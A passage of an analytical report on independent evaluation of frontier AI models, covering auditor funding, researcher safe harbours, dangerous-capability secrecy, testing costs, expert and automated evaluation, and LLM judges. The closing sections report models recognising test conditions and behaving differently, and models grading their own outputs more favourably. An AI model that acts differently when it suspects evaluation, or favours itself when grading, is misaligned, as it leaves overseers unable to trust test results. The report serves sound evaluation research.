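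The reviews are also evidence against the fear that evaluators will simply approve whatever a company writes. In METR (2026), a May review of an earlier risk report, METR published both its original assessment and an updated one. METR wrote the update expecting changes to Anthropic's text, and promised a further review if the final version differed in ways that affected its opinion. But METR has its own funding, and an auditor that needed the next contract might have been gentler.

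### Who pays, and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. An AI evaluator that wonders "Is my business going to dry up?", as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian put it to CNBC, could face the same temptation without taking a bribe or lying.

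Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded staff, although it says that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. METR refuses payment from companies, which avoids the most obvious conflict, but it receives free access to their models and discloses that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of their staff. The companies also decide which evaluators to invite. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic still applies them itself.

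Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so six companies would raise about $60 million to $300 million. A non-profit would run the fund, and assessors who work with a single company would have to rotate.

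The proposal deals well with payment and selection. It would also help to hire specialists whom no developer has a commercial reason to invite, if whoever runs the fund wants them. But a company could contribute every year and still refuse an assessor access to its training records. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

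### Account bans and safe harbours

Most outside researchers work without an invitation from the companies whose models they study, and those companies can shut them out. When Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of their models' sensitive flaws. A researcher who tried to get weapon instructions from a model in order to report the flaw broke the same rule as someone who wanted the weapon. The company could close the researcher's account or sue. Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

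Longpre et al. report, based on discussions among themselves and with colleagues, that researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble or shared their results only with friends. Companies ran access programmes for approved researchers, but people had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. These observations are informal, so they cannot show how much research never took place.

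Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts from suspension, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer use the model. Companies could let universities or non-profits decide which researchers qualify, or keep the decision themselves but explain suspensions and hear appeals. The idea comes from computer security, where the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research.

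One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Approval through a university addresses this better than an appeal after the event, but it would exclude some capable people without an institution, perhaps including amateurs like those who found that GPT-3 could reason step by step.

Safe harbours were not yet fully adopted in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues listed them among the steps developers and policymakers should take. They wanted the protection to depend on following established good practice and to preserve remedies for people harmed by research. The agreements of late 2026 protect evaluators whom a company has chosen. Longpre and colleagues had considered this kind of company-selected access insufficient.

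Outside evaluators face little legal risk on most subjects. A company has no reason to ban a linguist who tests a model's Khmer grammar, for example. The risk falls mainly on people who test for hazardous abilities, where companies also have the best arguments for secrecy.

### Dangerous knowledge and unreleased models

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains hard questions about making pathogens, along with the correct answers. Publishing the test, or the prompts that drew out the ability, could teach the subject to people who should not learn it. Even if only the score were published, a criminal would know which model to use. Leaks also become more likely as more people write and run such tests.

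In a recent example from cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models from each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. According to CNA, the White House had already repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Outside cryptographers cannot check these claims the way Valsorda checked the origin of the NIST seeds. But publishing the attacks could have let criminals use them before anyone had replaced the algorithms.

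The best reply to the case for secrecy is that a company can give more people access without publishing more. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That gave the public a second opinion, though it came from an allied government and not from the wider profession.

A simple calculation shows why the way a company shares its secrets matters as much as the number of people it admits. Suppose that each outside group has a probability $q$ of suffering a leak in a given year. If $n$ groups each hold all the material, the chance of at least one leak is

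$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a company gives every group all the material, and each group has an independent chance $q$ of 1% of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five groups and 40% with fifty, and any leak exposes everything. If the company instead gives each of the $n$ groups a different $1/n$ of the material, a leak exposes only that part. The expected share that leaks is then $n \times q \times 1/n = q$, or 1%, however many groups take part.

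Evaluators can often divide up capability testing this way, since a virologist doesn't need to see the cryptography questions, but they can't do the same when judging a whole company, because its risks depend on how models, security and management interact. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises, or letting AI systems summarise it.

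Even careful organisations risk leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

Developers have tried vetted access several times, always on a small scale. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied four developers' internal models, and the companies also let it read the models' unedited reasoning. No redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report stated otherwise. The embedded METR team, SecureBio's reviews and the OpenAI pilot followed the same general approach. These arrangements show that outsiders can study unreleased models and publish at least some unwelcome conclusions, but the approach is largely untested with dozens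 of groups from different fields.

Secrecy about weapons also cannot justify keeping most specialists from testing models on ordinary subjects. A court interpreter who wants to know how well an unreleased model translates Vietnamese testimony can test it without any dangerous information. But Anthropic expects its evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models, and few court interpreters have it. The others would have to join an organisation that has this expertise or wait for the model's release.

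## Cost, skill and credit

Once a model is on sale, the court interpreter can test its Vietnamese without permission. But the test takes money, skill and free time, and the interpreter may reasonably ask what they would gain from it.

### The bill for running a model

Asking a chatbot a few questions costs almost nothing. A test becomes expensive when an agent works through each task in many steps, because developers charge by the token and the software usually resends the whole record of the model's work at every step. Because of this, input made up about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of financial work in the construction industry.

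Even so, that test is cheap. Five attempts at each of its 40 tasks would cost about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8 at list prices, and less than $3 with an open-weight model. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), an agent acts on behalf of patients in 47 simulated cases. Three attempts at each case cost about $770 with Claude Opus 5, or $5.46 an attempt. An article on Hugging Face, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), reports that one run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost up to $2,829. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500.

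Running a benchmark once is rarely enough to show how reliably a model performs. On the construction test, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of single attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks in all five attempts. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents through many benchmarks with the same software, spent about $40,000 on a single pass of nine models through nine benchmarks. Eight passes would cost about $320,000. The project's researchers left out one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected that test alone to cost $20,000.

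Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates from five benchmarks that the price of any given level of ability has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, matching the result of a $2,829 test would cost about $220 a year later. A hospital that is content with last year's ability can therefore save a lot by waiting, but somebody who wants to know what the newest model can do cannot. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), overall benchmarking costs have risen even as prices fell, and independent testing has shifted from universities towards private firms that can afford it.

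Testers with little money may also underestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest limits on computing make models look less capable at hacking than they are. A poorly funded tester's failure to find an ability is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it than a well-funded tester's failure.

Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test that many organisations could afford. The technology site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts at each. The test cost about $129. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine at a third of Fable's price. With so few attempts, the margin of error on the difference between two models is over 30 percentage points,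 so nobody could tell from this test which was better.

### Ways to cut the bill

For older benchmarks made of plain questions, testers can run a small selection and get nearly the same ranking of models with a hundredth of the computing. The savings are much smaller for agent benchmarks, where running only the tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting early in an attempt whether the agent will succeed. These shortcuts are useful for comparing models, but they work badly for finding unexpected abilities, because a surprise is most likely to come from an attempt that everyone expected to fail.

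*FutureSim* (2026), a test of how agents adapt to world events, used ordinary subscriptions at about $220 a month for the most expensive models. The paper suggests that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. But a subscriber tests the company's whole agent product, so it is harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model.

Shared software has cut a round of agent testing from weeks to hours, but testing still needs people who can read the logs. Faults in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs on two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks. The project has paused tests of new models to work on reliability. Testers could also share their results so that others don't have to pay to repeat the same runs. Every Eval Ever, a public collection in a common format, already holds results from dozens of contributors.

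Companies sometimes give evaluators free use of their models, which removes the cost of access but creates a security risk. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that attackers stole METR's access key in March and used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone noticed, weeks later. METR was not paying for the credits. A university department or a patients' association that lost such a key might not get another.

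### A budget for one small test

Suppose a group of lawyers in Lisbon wants to know how well AI agents advise tenants. They plan 100 tasks, each with documents to read and a letter to draft. They could estimate the cost of writing each task at $200, which was the prize pool per finished question in Humanity's Last Exam. A second lawyer then solves each task without seeing the answer, which takes an hour at an assumed $100. The group runs each task three times, at the patient-advocacy price of $5.46 an attempt.

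| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | 100 × $200 | $20,000 |
| Checking the tasks | 100 × $100 | $10,000 |
| Running four models | 4 × 100 × 3 × $5.46 | $6,552 |
| Total | | $36,552 |

People account for 82% of the budget. The $200 figure is probably too low, since most contributors to the exam worked in exchange for authorship and a drafting task takes longer to write than a short question. Each later model adds $1,638, so running costs exceed the lawyers' fees at the nineteenth model, or at the seventh with eight attempts per task instead of three.

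The lawyers could instead have an AI system write the tasks. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of research agents, spent $1,611 on model calls to build 144 cases, or about $11 each, but it kept only a fifth of the cases it built. If the discarded cases cost the same, each kept case cost about $56, which is still far below the lawyers' $300. That figure excludes the researchers' time.

### What subject experts find hard

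Money will not help much if the experts cannot do what the test requires. The closest look at this problem is *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), which follows three developers at a private American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 as they built a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, observed its work for about 71 hours, and interviewed the developers and the teaching consultants who served as its experts.

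The developers wanted a second language model to score the chatbot's replies against written criteria. Their draft criteria came from online guides and were too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria. The experts kept drifting into deciding how they would like the chatbot to reply. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing", one of them said. Most had never attended such a workshop, and some wanted to read the criteria in advance to connect them with their own work.

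The experts began to understand the judge's role only when the developers showed them sample scores with the judge's explanations. An expert who would have given a 2 can see from a bare score of 4 out of 5 that something is wrong. An explanation shows how the judge applied the criterion, so the expert can find and change the wording that caused the error. The experts clarified wording, adjusted scales and added context, but they couldn't rerun the judge during the session to test their changes, so their edits stayed small. One expert asked for this kind of live feedback.

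One developer guessed that expert help would raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine. Nobody measured the effect, and the developers were a single team at one university. They also asked experts to score whole conversations by hand, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over.

### Knowing a subject and knowing a model

The teaching consultants only had to judge answers. Someone who tests a model directly must also get it to do its best, and subject knowledge helps very little with that. An agent's result depends on the software around the model, the tools it can use and the number of steps it may take. When VentureBeat raised its limit from 70 to 100 tool uses per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 10 attempts instead of nine. One extra success could be luck, but other differences are too large to be luck. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828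 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent to check 40 prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and the agent stops after 25. The pharmacist can tell that the 25 answers are correct, but reports that the model cannot handle a full list. An engineer would look at the log, see that the agent had reached its step limit, and raise the limit. But the engineer might then miss a serious mistake among the 40 answers.

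Training seems to narrow the gap. Ren and colleagues cite research in which people without experience did better at red-teaming when they had prompt templates to fill in. But people who use the same templates will tend to look in the same places, which makes templates less useful for discovery. An hour with an engineer and a few scored examples would probably help the pharmacist more than a general course on AI.

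### Ten working days

Almost everyone who has another job has too little time to evaluate a model before its release. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days. It used five tasks, one of them based on a competition to train a small language model quickly. A full-time tester could work 80 hours in that time, but a volunteer with two free hours each evening could work only 20. The university study took 12 weeks, six times as long, and also needed approval from an ethics board.

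Evaluators who test a model after its release have no deadline, but the model soon has a successor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 by June 2026, Fable 5.1 by September and Fable 5.2 in November. The patient-advocacy test appeared in October with results for Claude Opus 5, but METR had already published its summary of the newer Opus 5.5 in September. A study of an older model can still teach people a lot about testing, but buyers and regulators mostly want to know about the current one.

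The best remedy is to prepare a test in advance and run it on each new model. The construction test is designed for this, and rerunning it costs about $35 to $57 for each of the larger Claude models. The Lisbon lawyers could do the same in a day or two for $1,638. But this approach favours abilities that someone has already thought of, and the tests need constant renewal as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

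### When the tasks leak

A published test also loses value when its tasks and answers end up in training data. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that a model can really solve and $\lambda$ the share it has seen and memorised. If memorised tasks are a random sample and the model gets all of them right, its score will be

$$\text{score} = a + \lambda(1-a)$$

A model that can solve half of the tasks and has memorised 30% of them scores 65%. It outscores a better model that can solve 60% and has memorised none.

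Evaluators can protect a test by holding some tasks back and comparing scores on the published and hidden tasks. In this example, the first model would score 65% on the published tasks and 50% on the hidden ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a 2024 review of 17 agent benchmarks, in which seven had no hidden tasks and five had hidden tasks of the wrong kind. For instance, unseen tasks on familiar websites don't test whether an agent can cope with any website.

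Leaks can also come from the software around a model. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one agent set-up after finding in the logs that test data had leaked through it.

Contributors also lose credit for tasks they keep secret. If the Lisbon lawyers hide 30 of their 100 tasks, they will have spent $9,000 on work they cannot show to colleagues or list among their publications.

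### Pay, authorship or nothing

Rewards for contributors vary widely. The teaching consultants received an hourly wage. Humanity's Last Exam paid a minority of its contributors and offered the rest co-authorship, which costs the organisers nothing and is worth much more to an academic than to a nurse. People who vote on Arena get free answers but no credit. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but its staff have salaries.

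Ren and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that volunteers from marginalised groups often do the reviews of fairness and bias inside companies. Their managers may not notice this work, and it rarely earns them promotion. Ren and colleagues also cite research which found that companies tend to have subject experts and field workers collect data but give them little say in how a system is designed.

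Some of the teaching consultants worried less about pay than about what would happen to their knowledge. They had typed advice into a simulated conversation with a lecturer, and the developers used these dialogues as a pattern for 1,000 artificial ones, then trained the chatbot on those. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", one consultant said. The consultants accepted this partly because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state how a project will use each contribution, and suggest authorship or shared rights, but they had not tried these.

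Organisers have attracted contributors most successfully with prizes and authorship, but the exam's error rates suggest that rewarding questions simply because models fail them is risky. In December 2023 METR tried a bounty that sensibly asked for ideas, detailed specifications and working code separately, so people who could not program could still contribute.

### Is participation mostly for show?

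Some critics think that many invitations to take part benefit only the organisers. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of these criticisms. Sloane and colleagues use the phrase "participation washing" for projects that take people's labour or goodwill while claiming to empower them. Delgado and colleagues found that most participation comes after developers have made the main design decisions. Corbett and colleagues graded recent projects on a scale from informing citizens to giving them control, and placed most of the projects near the bottom.

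Evaluators are especially open to the second charge, because a test of a finished model comes too late to affect how that model was built. A community that finds a model gives contemptuous responses to its dialect may only be able to report the problem. The charge applies less to a chemist who writes a question about solvents, because the chemist is supplying information and can do that well without any control over the company. It applies fully when a company presents an afternoon of public testing as proof that the public had a say.

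Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, collected 131 AI projects in which affected people or front-line workers could influence decisions. People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57). Only 16 projects involved them in training a model, and only nine in developing one. Communities led 39 of the projects and only six were public consultations, which looks much better than what Corbett and colleagues describe.

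The two findings are compatible, because Mushkani excluded projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions. The collection therefore cannot show how common it is for participants to have no influence. It also relies on public documents, which project organisers usually write. Only 29 of the 131 records include an end date, so it is hard to tell how long most of these arrangements last.

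### Depth or numbers

The university team tried both deep and broad involvement, and each had drawbacks. The workshops took nine hours of experts' time in total and produced careful discussion of a few criteria. The simulated conversations drew in 18 experts, who worked whenever they liked and produced more than 130 dialogues. But one participant could do only two or three at a time before the scenarios became repetitive, and experts felt that short typed replies left out much of their reasoning.

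An organiser with 90 paid hours can give six experts 15 hours each or 180 people half an hour each. Many of the 180 would still be working out what the task was when their time ran out, so the six experts are the better choice for writing good criteria for marking legal advice. The larger group is better for finding out whether a model understands regional accents, because the task needs little explanation and each person brings something the others don't have.

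### Missing countries and languages

The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of Mushkani's 131 projects. Asia, where most people live, has 11, and Latin America has seven. Mushkani warns that these figures partly reflect the search, which relied mainly on English and German web pages. The search would probably miss a project that a village association documented in Tamil, and the project's findings probably wouldn't reach most developers either.

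A test in a new language can be surprisingly cheap. For *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) built a test of roughly 1,700 items in Danish, which about six million people speak. They took 605 items from the official citizenship test and translated 125 common-sense questions themselves, with a second author checking each by answering it. Running the open models took about 100 hours on one specialised processor, or $250 at the $2.50 an hour that the Hugging Face article assumes. Access to commercial models cost extra. Volunteers compared pairs of models in 477 responses.

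The test's ranking agreed well with the volunteers' preferences (a correlation of about 0.8). It agreed less with two well-known English rankings, at about 0.5, but that correlation is very uncertain because the test shared only 12 models with one ranking and 15 with the other. The models date from 2024 and their scores no longer matter, but the method still works for a group that wants to know whether it can trust an English ranking in its own language.

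Danish is an easy case, however, because the government had already written the citizenship questions and reading researchers had published school tests. For a language with few written tests, somebody has to write the material from scratch. Translation does not always help. The Lisbon lawyers' tasks would be useless in Brazil, where people also speak Portuguese but tenancy law is different, so a Brazilian version would cost close to another $30,000.

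Elmqvist and colleagues describe the most encouraging precedent, in which Nekoto and colleagues built machine translation for more than 30 African languages. The contributors often had no formal training in the field, and the project also produced new datasets and benchmarks. Elmqvist and colleagues also cite the view that participation can grow only with investment comparable to what commercial AI received. That may be true of building models, but it seems too pessimistic about testing them, since three people and an existing citizenship exam were enough to start testing models on Danish.

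## Can AI systems do the broad testing?

The Lisbon lawyers would spend about $30,000 to write and check 100 tasks. A language model can draft 100 tasks on tenancy law in minutes, and 100 more on musicology or Danish grammar, for very little money. If models can also run the tests and mark the answers, most of the barriers of cost, time and skill disappear, and the case for recruiting people from many fields becomes much weaker.

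Automated testers already have some knowledge of more subjects than any small team does. In the earlier calculation, one tester with insider knowledge of all 50 fields would find 200 of the 1,000 hidden capabilities, the same number that 100 people from a single field would find together. A second copy of the same model would probably find mostly the same ones. These findings also count only if the model's tasks make sense and it marks the answers correctly.

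### A model that explores another model

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the model that does the testing the scientist and the model under test the subject. One model can play both parts. The system, Automated Capability Discovery, works in a loop:

1. The program keeps an archive of earlier tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and shows the scientist a random selection.
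2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as computer code, including the instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It looks for errors in its own work and adjusts the difficulty to the subject.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step. A program scores the answers if there is one right solution, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the rest.
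5. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and the loop starts again.

When GPT-4o both wrote the tasks and was tested on them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including legal interpretation, poetry and game design. Each task cost about $0.10 to create, so even 5,000 would cost about $500, less than the lawyers would pay for two tasks. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, which suggests that a longer search would have found many more.

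When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, the system found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Some were much stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. Part of the increase may come from a looser standard for novelty, since the scientist also judges which tasks are new. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists, because each tends to generate a different style of task.

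They checked the results with an online survey. Respondents considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated judge's marks agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge passed. The judge erred slightly towards passing wrong answers, and agreement fell on tasks that respondents rated very difficult. But the respondents were not specialists, so their marks on the hardest tasks may have been wrong too.

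Two examples from Lu and colleagues show how hard the checking is. In one, GPT-4o has to identify a solid from three flat views. The front view appears to show a square 4 units on each side with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total of 7, but the side view is only 5 units tall. GPT-4o describes a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

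In the other example, GPT-4o has to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and then replace "dog" with "cat". It leaves "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues count as a puzzling failure. Most people would expect "Cat", but a programmer following the steps literally would also leave "Dog", because capitalising had already changed "dog" to "Dog". A geometry teacher would probably have rejected the first task, and this one needed clearer wording.

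The system also writes a report on its findings, and its report on GPT-4o gives success rates of 97.75% for scientific reasoning and experiment design, 97.5% for historical analysis and 56.13% for advanced mathematics. GPT-4o may have been much worse at mathematics, but lenient grading in the other two areas would produce the same pattern. A program can often check a mathematical answer, whereas somebody has to judge the design of an experiment, and here GPT-4o was judging itself. Lu and colleagues advise people to use the system to "augment, not replace" existing tests.

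### Testing where the prediction is least certain

Automated Capability Discovery can explore any domain. Active Learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), the system in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, starts from a chosen domain and is designed to cover it with as few tests as possible. The researchers chose mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini divided it into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving differential equations, and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions. The same model then checked each solution in a separate pass.

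Testing a model on every problem is expensive, so ACE predicts some of the scores. A text encoder converts each capability's description into a list of numbers, and similar descriptions get similar numbers. ACE reduces these lists to points on a two-dimensional map and assumes that neighbouring capabilities have similar scores. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a score for every point on the map and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

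Suppose that ACE has tested one capability, with negligible error, and that the uncertainty (variance) far away from it is 1. With the standard choice of similarity function, the uncertainty at distance $d$ is

$$\text{variance}(d) = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If $\ell = 1$, the variance is 0.22 at distance 0.5, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Having tested linear equations, ACE might therefore skip factoring expressions, a close neighbour, and test Markov chains, which are further away. This rule always picks the most uncertain capability. Another rule picks the one whose result should most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole map. In a trial on scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, the two rules reduced the prediction error about equally well, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

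The formula uses distances but not scores, so once $\ell$ is fixed, a surprising result does not lead ACE to test more capabilities nearby. The method also assumes that abilities change smoothly from one topic to the next, which is often untrue of jagged models. Scores on nearby topics would not predict, for example, that a text-completion model can play chess. In these experiments, ACE also chose only from a fixed list of 78 capabilities, though the researchers plan to let it add new ones as it goes.

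To check the tasks, they solved 180 of the problems by hand and compared their answers with the automated checker's verdicts.

| | Checker accepted the solution | Checker rejected the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Solution was right | 158 | 14 |
| Solution was wrong | 1 | 7 |

The checker was right in 165 cases, or 91.7%. Accepting every solution would have been right in 172, or 95.6%. The checker is still useful because it cut the share of wrong solutions from 4.4% to 0.6%, but it also discarded 14 good tasks. If those were harder than average, discarding them made the test easier. The sample contained only eight wrong solutions, so the true share of wrong solutions that the checker catches could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

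Each capability had 109 problems on average, but many resembled one another, so an evaluator learns less from them than from 109 varied problems. Mathematics is also among the easiest subjects for this method because most of its problems have one right answer.

### Judges calibrated on experts

For news reporting, legal advice or medicine, an automated judge needs a person to define a good answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which experts set the standard and a machine applies it. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds such judges.

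They first interview senior practitioners about real AI answers and ask what led to each judgement. From the interviews, a small group writes standards, each with a rating scale. Other experts then label a set of answers independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. When experts keep disagreeing about the same point, the team rewrites the standard. Engineers then build the judge and adjust it until it reproduces the experts' labels. They cannot change the standards at this stage, so they cannot make the judge look better by redefining what it should find.

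The first trial covered how AI models report the news. Two experts who had not helped write the sourcing standards labelled the sources that models cited, and two experts judged whether whole answers were politically neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They wanted at least 0.67.

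| Question | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is it? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the outlet? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does a biased answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The second column shows that the judge could reproduce most of the experts' verdicts on answers it had not seen. The two columns use different scales, so comparing them does not show that the judge was better than the experts.

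Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build their own judges of source quality. The agents got a short task description and some examples, but no expert labels, and had one chance to revise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts about bad sources was 0.03 for Claude's judge, 0.30 for Codex's and 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. The expert-guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 when ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, but this was still more than twice as high as the others.

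Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that encoding expert reasoning is "the critical step that prompt engineering alone cannot replace." Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. One revision is not much prompt engineering, and nobody had told the two agents how the panel defined a bad source, which included outlets writing outside their core competence. The comparison shows that a capable model does not infer a panel's standards from a brief description. That matters, but the same model may be able to apply those standards once it has them.

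Experts still do a lot of work under this method. The team spent several hundred hours on interviews across different fields, and experts labelled roughly 380 items to build and test the source judge. After that, the judge can mark any number of answers of the same kind. The method suits questions that evaluators will ask about every new model much better than one-off surprises, for which no standard exists yet. Goldfarb and colleagues also point out that expert consensus is not the same as truth and that another equally qualified panel might set different standards, as mathematicians with different ideas about proofs surely would.

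### Weaknesses that models share

A model may favour itself when it writes or marks a test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly in machine translation and found a bias strong enough for each model to rank itself first. Part of the bias came from the marking and part from the test texts, since a model tends to write in a style that suits it. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's models gave an average of 79.94 points to answers from their own family and 70.94 to other answers, though some of the gap may be because their family's answers were better. DeepSeek's models showed almost no gap.

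Other researchers have looked for favouritism and not found it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from four families write tests of spotting anomalies in text, and no family came top on its own test. *SemVerBench* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on questions written by its own family, but there were only 60 such questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

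The difference probably comes from the kind of answer. Judging the quality of translations and free-form replies leaves room for taste, but an anomaly is either in the marked place or not. Evaluators can reduce favouritism by having one company's model write the tests and other companies' models grade them.

Swapping one model for another does not help when they share a weakness. *SemVerBench* tested whether models understand the rules that decide which versions of a program satisfy another program's requirements. Every model failed in the same few corner cases, including on questions from official test suites. The researchers could see this because they got the right answers by running two existing pieces of software. If they had taken the answers from a panel of models, the shared mistakes could have ended up in the answer key.

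The ACE paper suggests using a varied panel of models as judges to counter bias. If each judge is wrong on 10% of questions and the errors are independent, a majority of three judges is wrong on 2.8% of questions and a majority of nine on about 0.1%. But if all the judges share half of their errors, a majority of three is wrong on about 5.8% and a majority of nine on about 5%, and adding more judges cannot take the rate below 5%.

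Nobody knows the real share. *RankLLM* (2026) tested 30 models on 35,550 questions. On only 246 of those questions (0.69%) did a single model family account for more than 90% of the weight of the wrong answers. This counts only extreme cases, but it suggests that one company's models are seldom the only ones to get a question wrong. A human specialist adds more to such a panel than a tenth model, because the specialist is more likely to make different mistakes.

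### Models that recognise a test

Even when an automated tester marks answers correctly, its results can also mislead, because the model being tested may behave differently when it suspects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked directly, and models may notice less when nobody asks.

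According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. This is a problem for automated testing because machine-written tests consist largely of synthetic data. People who test a model on their own unfinished work avoid this problem because the tasks are real.

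A model's belief about a test's purpose can matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that models will behave better when watched. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use.

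Infobae reports that models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was testing their resistance to malicious instructions planted by an attacker succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they mistook the warning for the attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in an evaluation, the results changed little, but the success rate rose substantially when agents were told the right purpose and fell substantially when they were told the wrong one. The tests only approximately matched real situations, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

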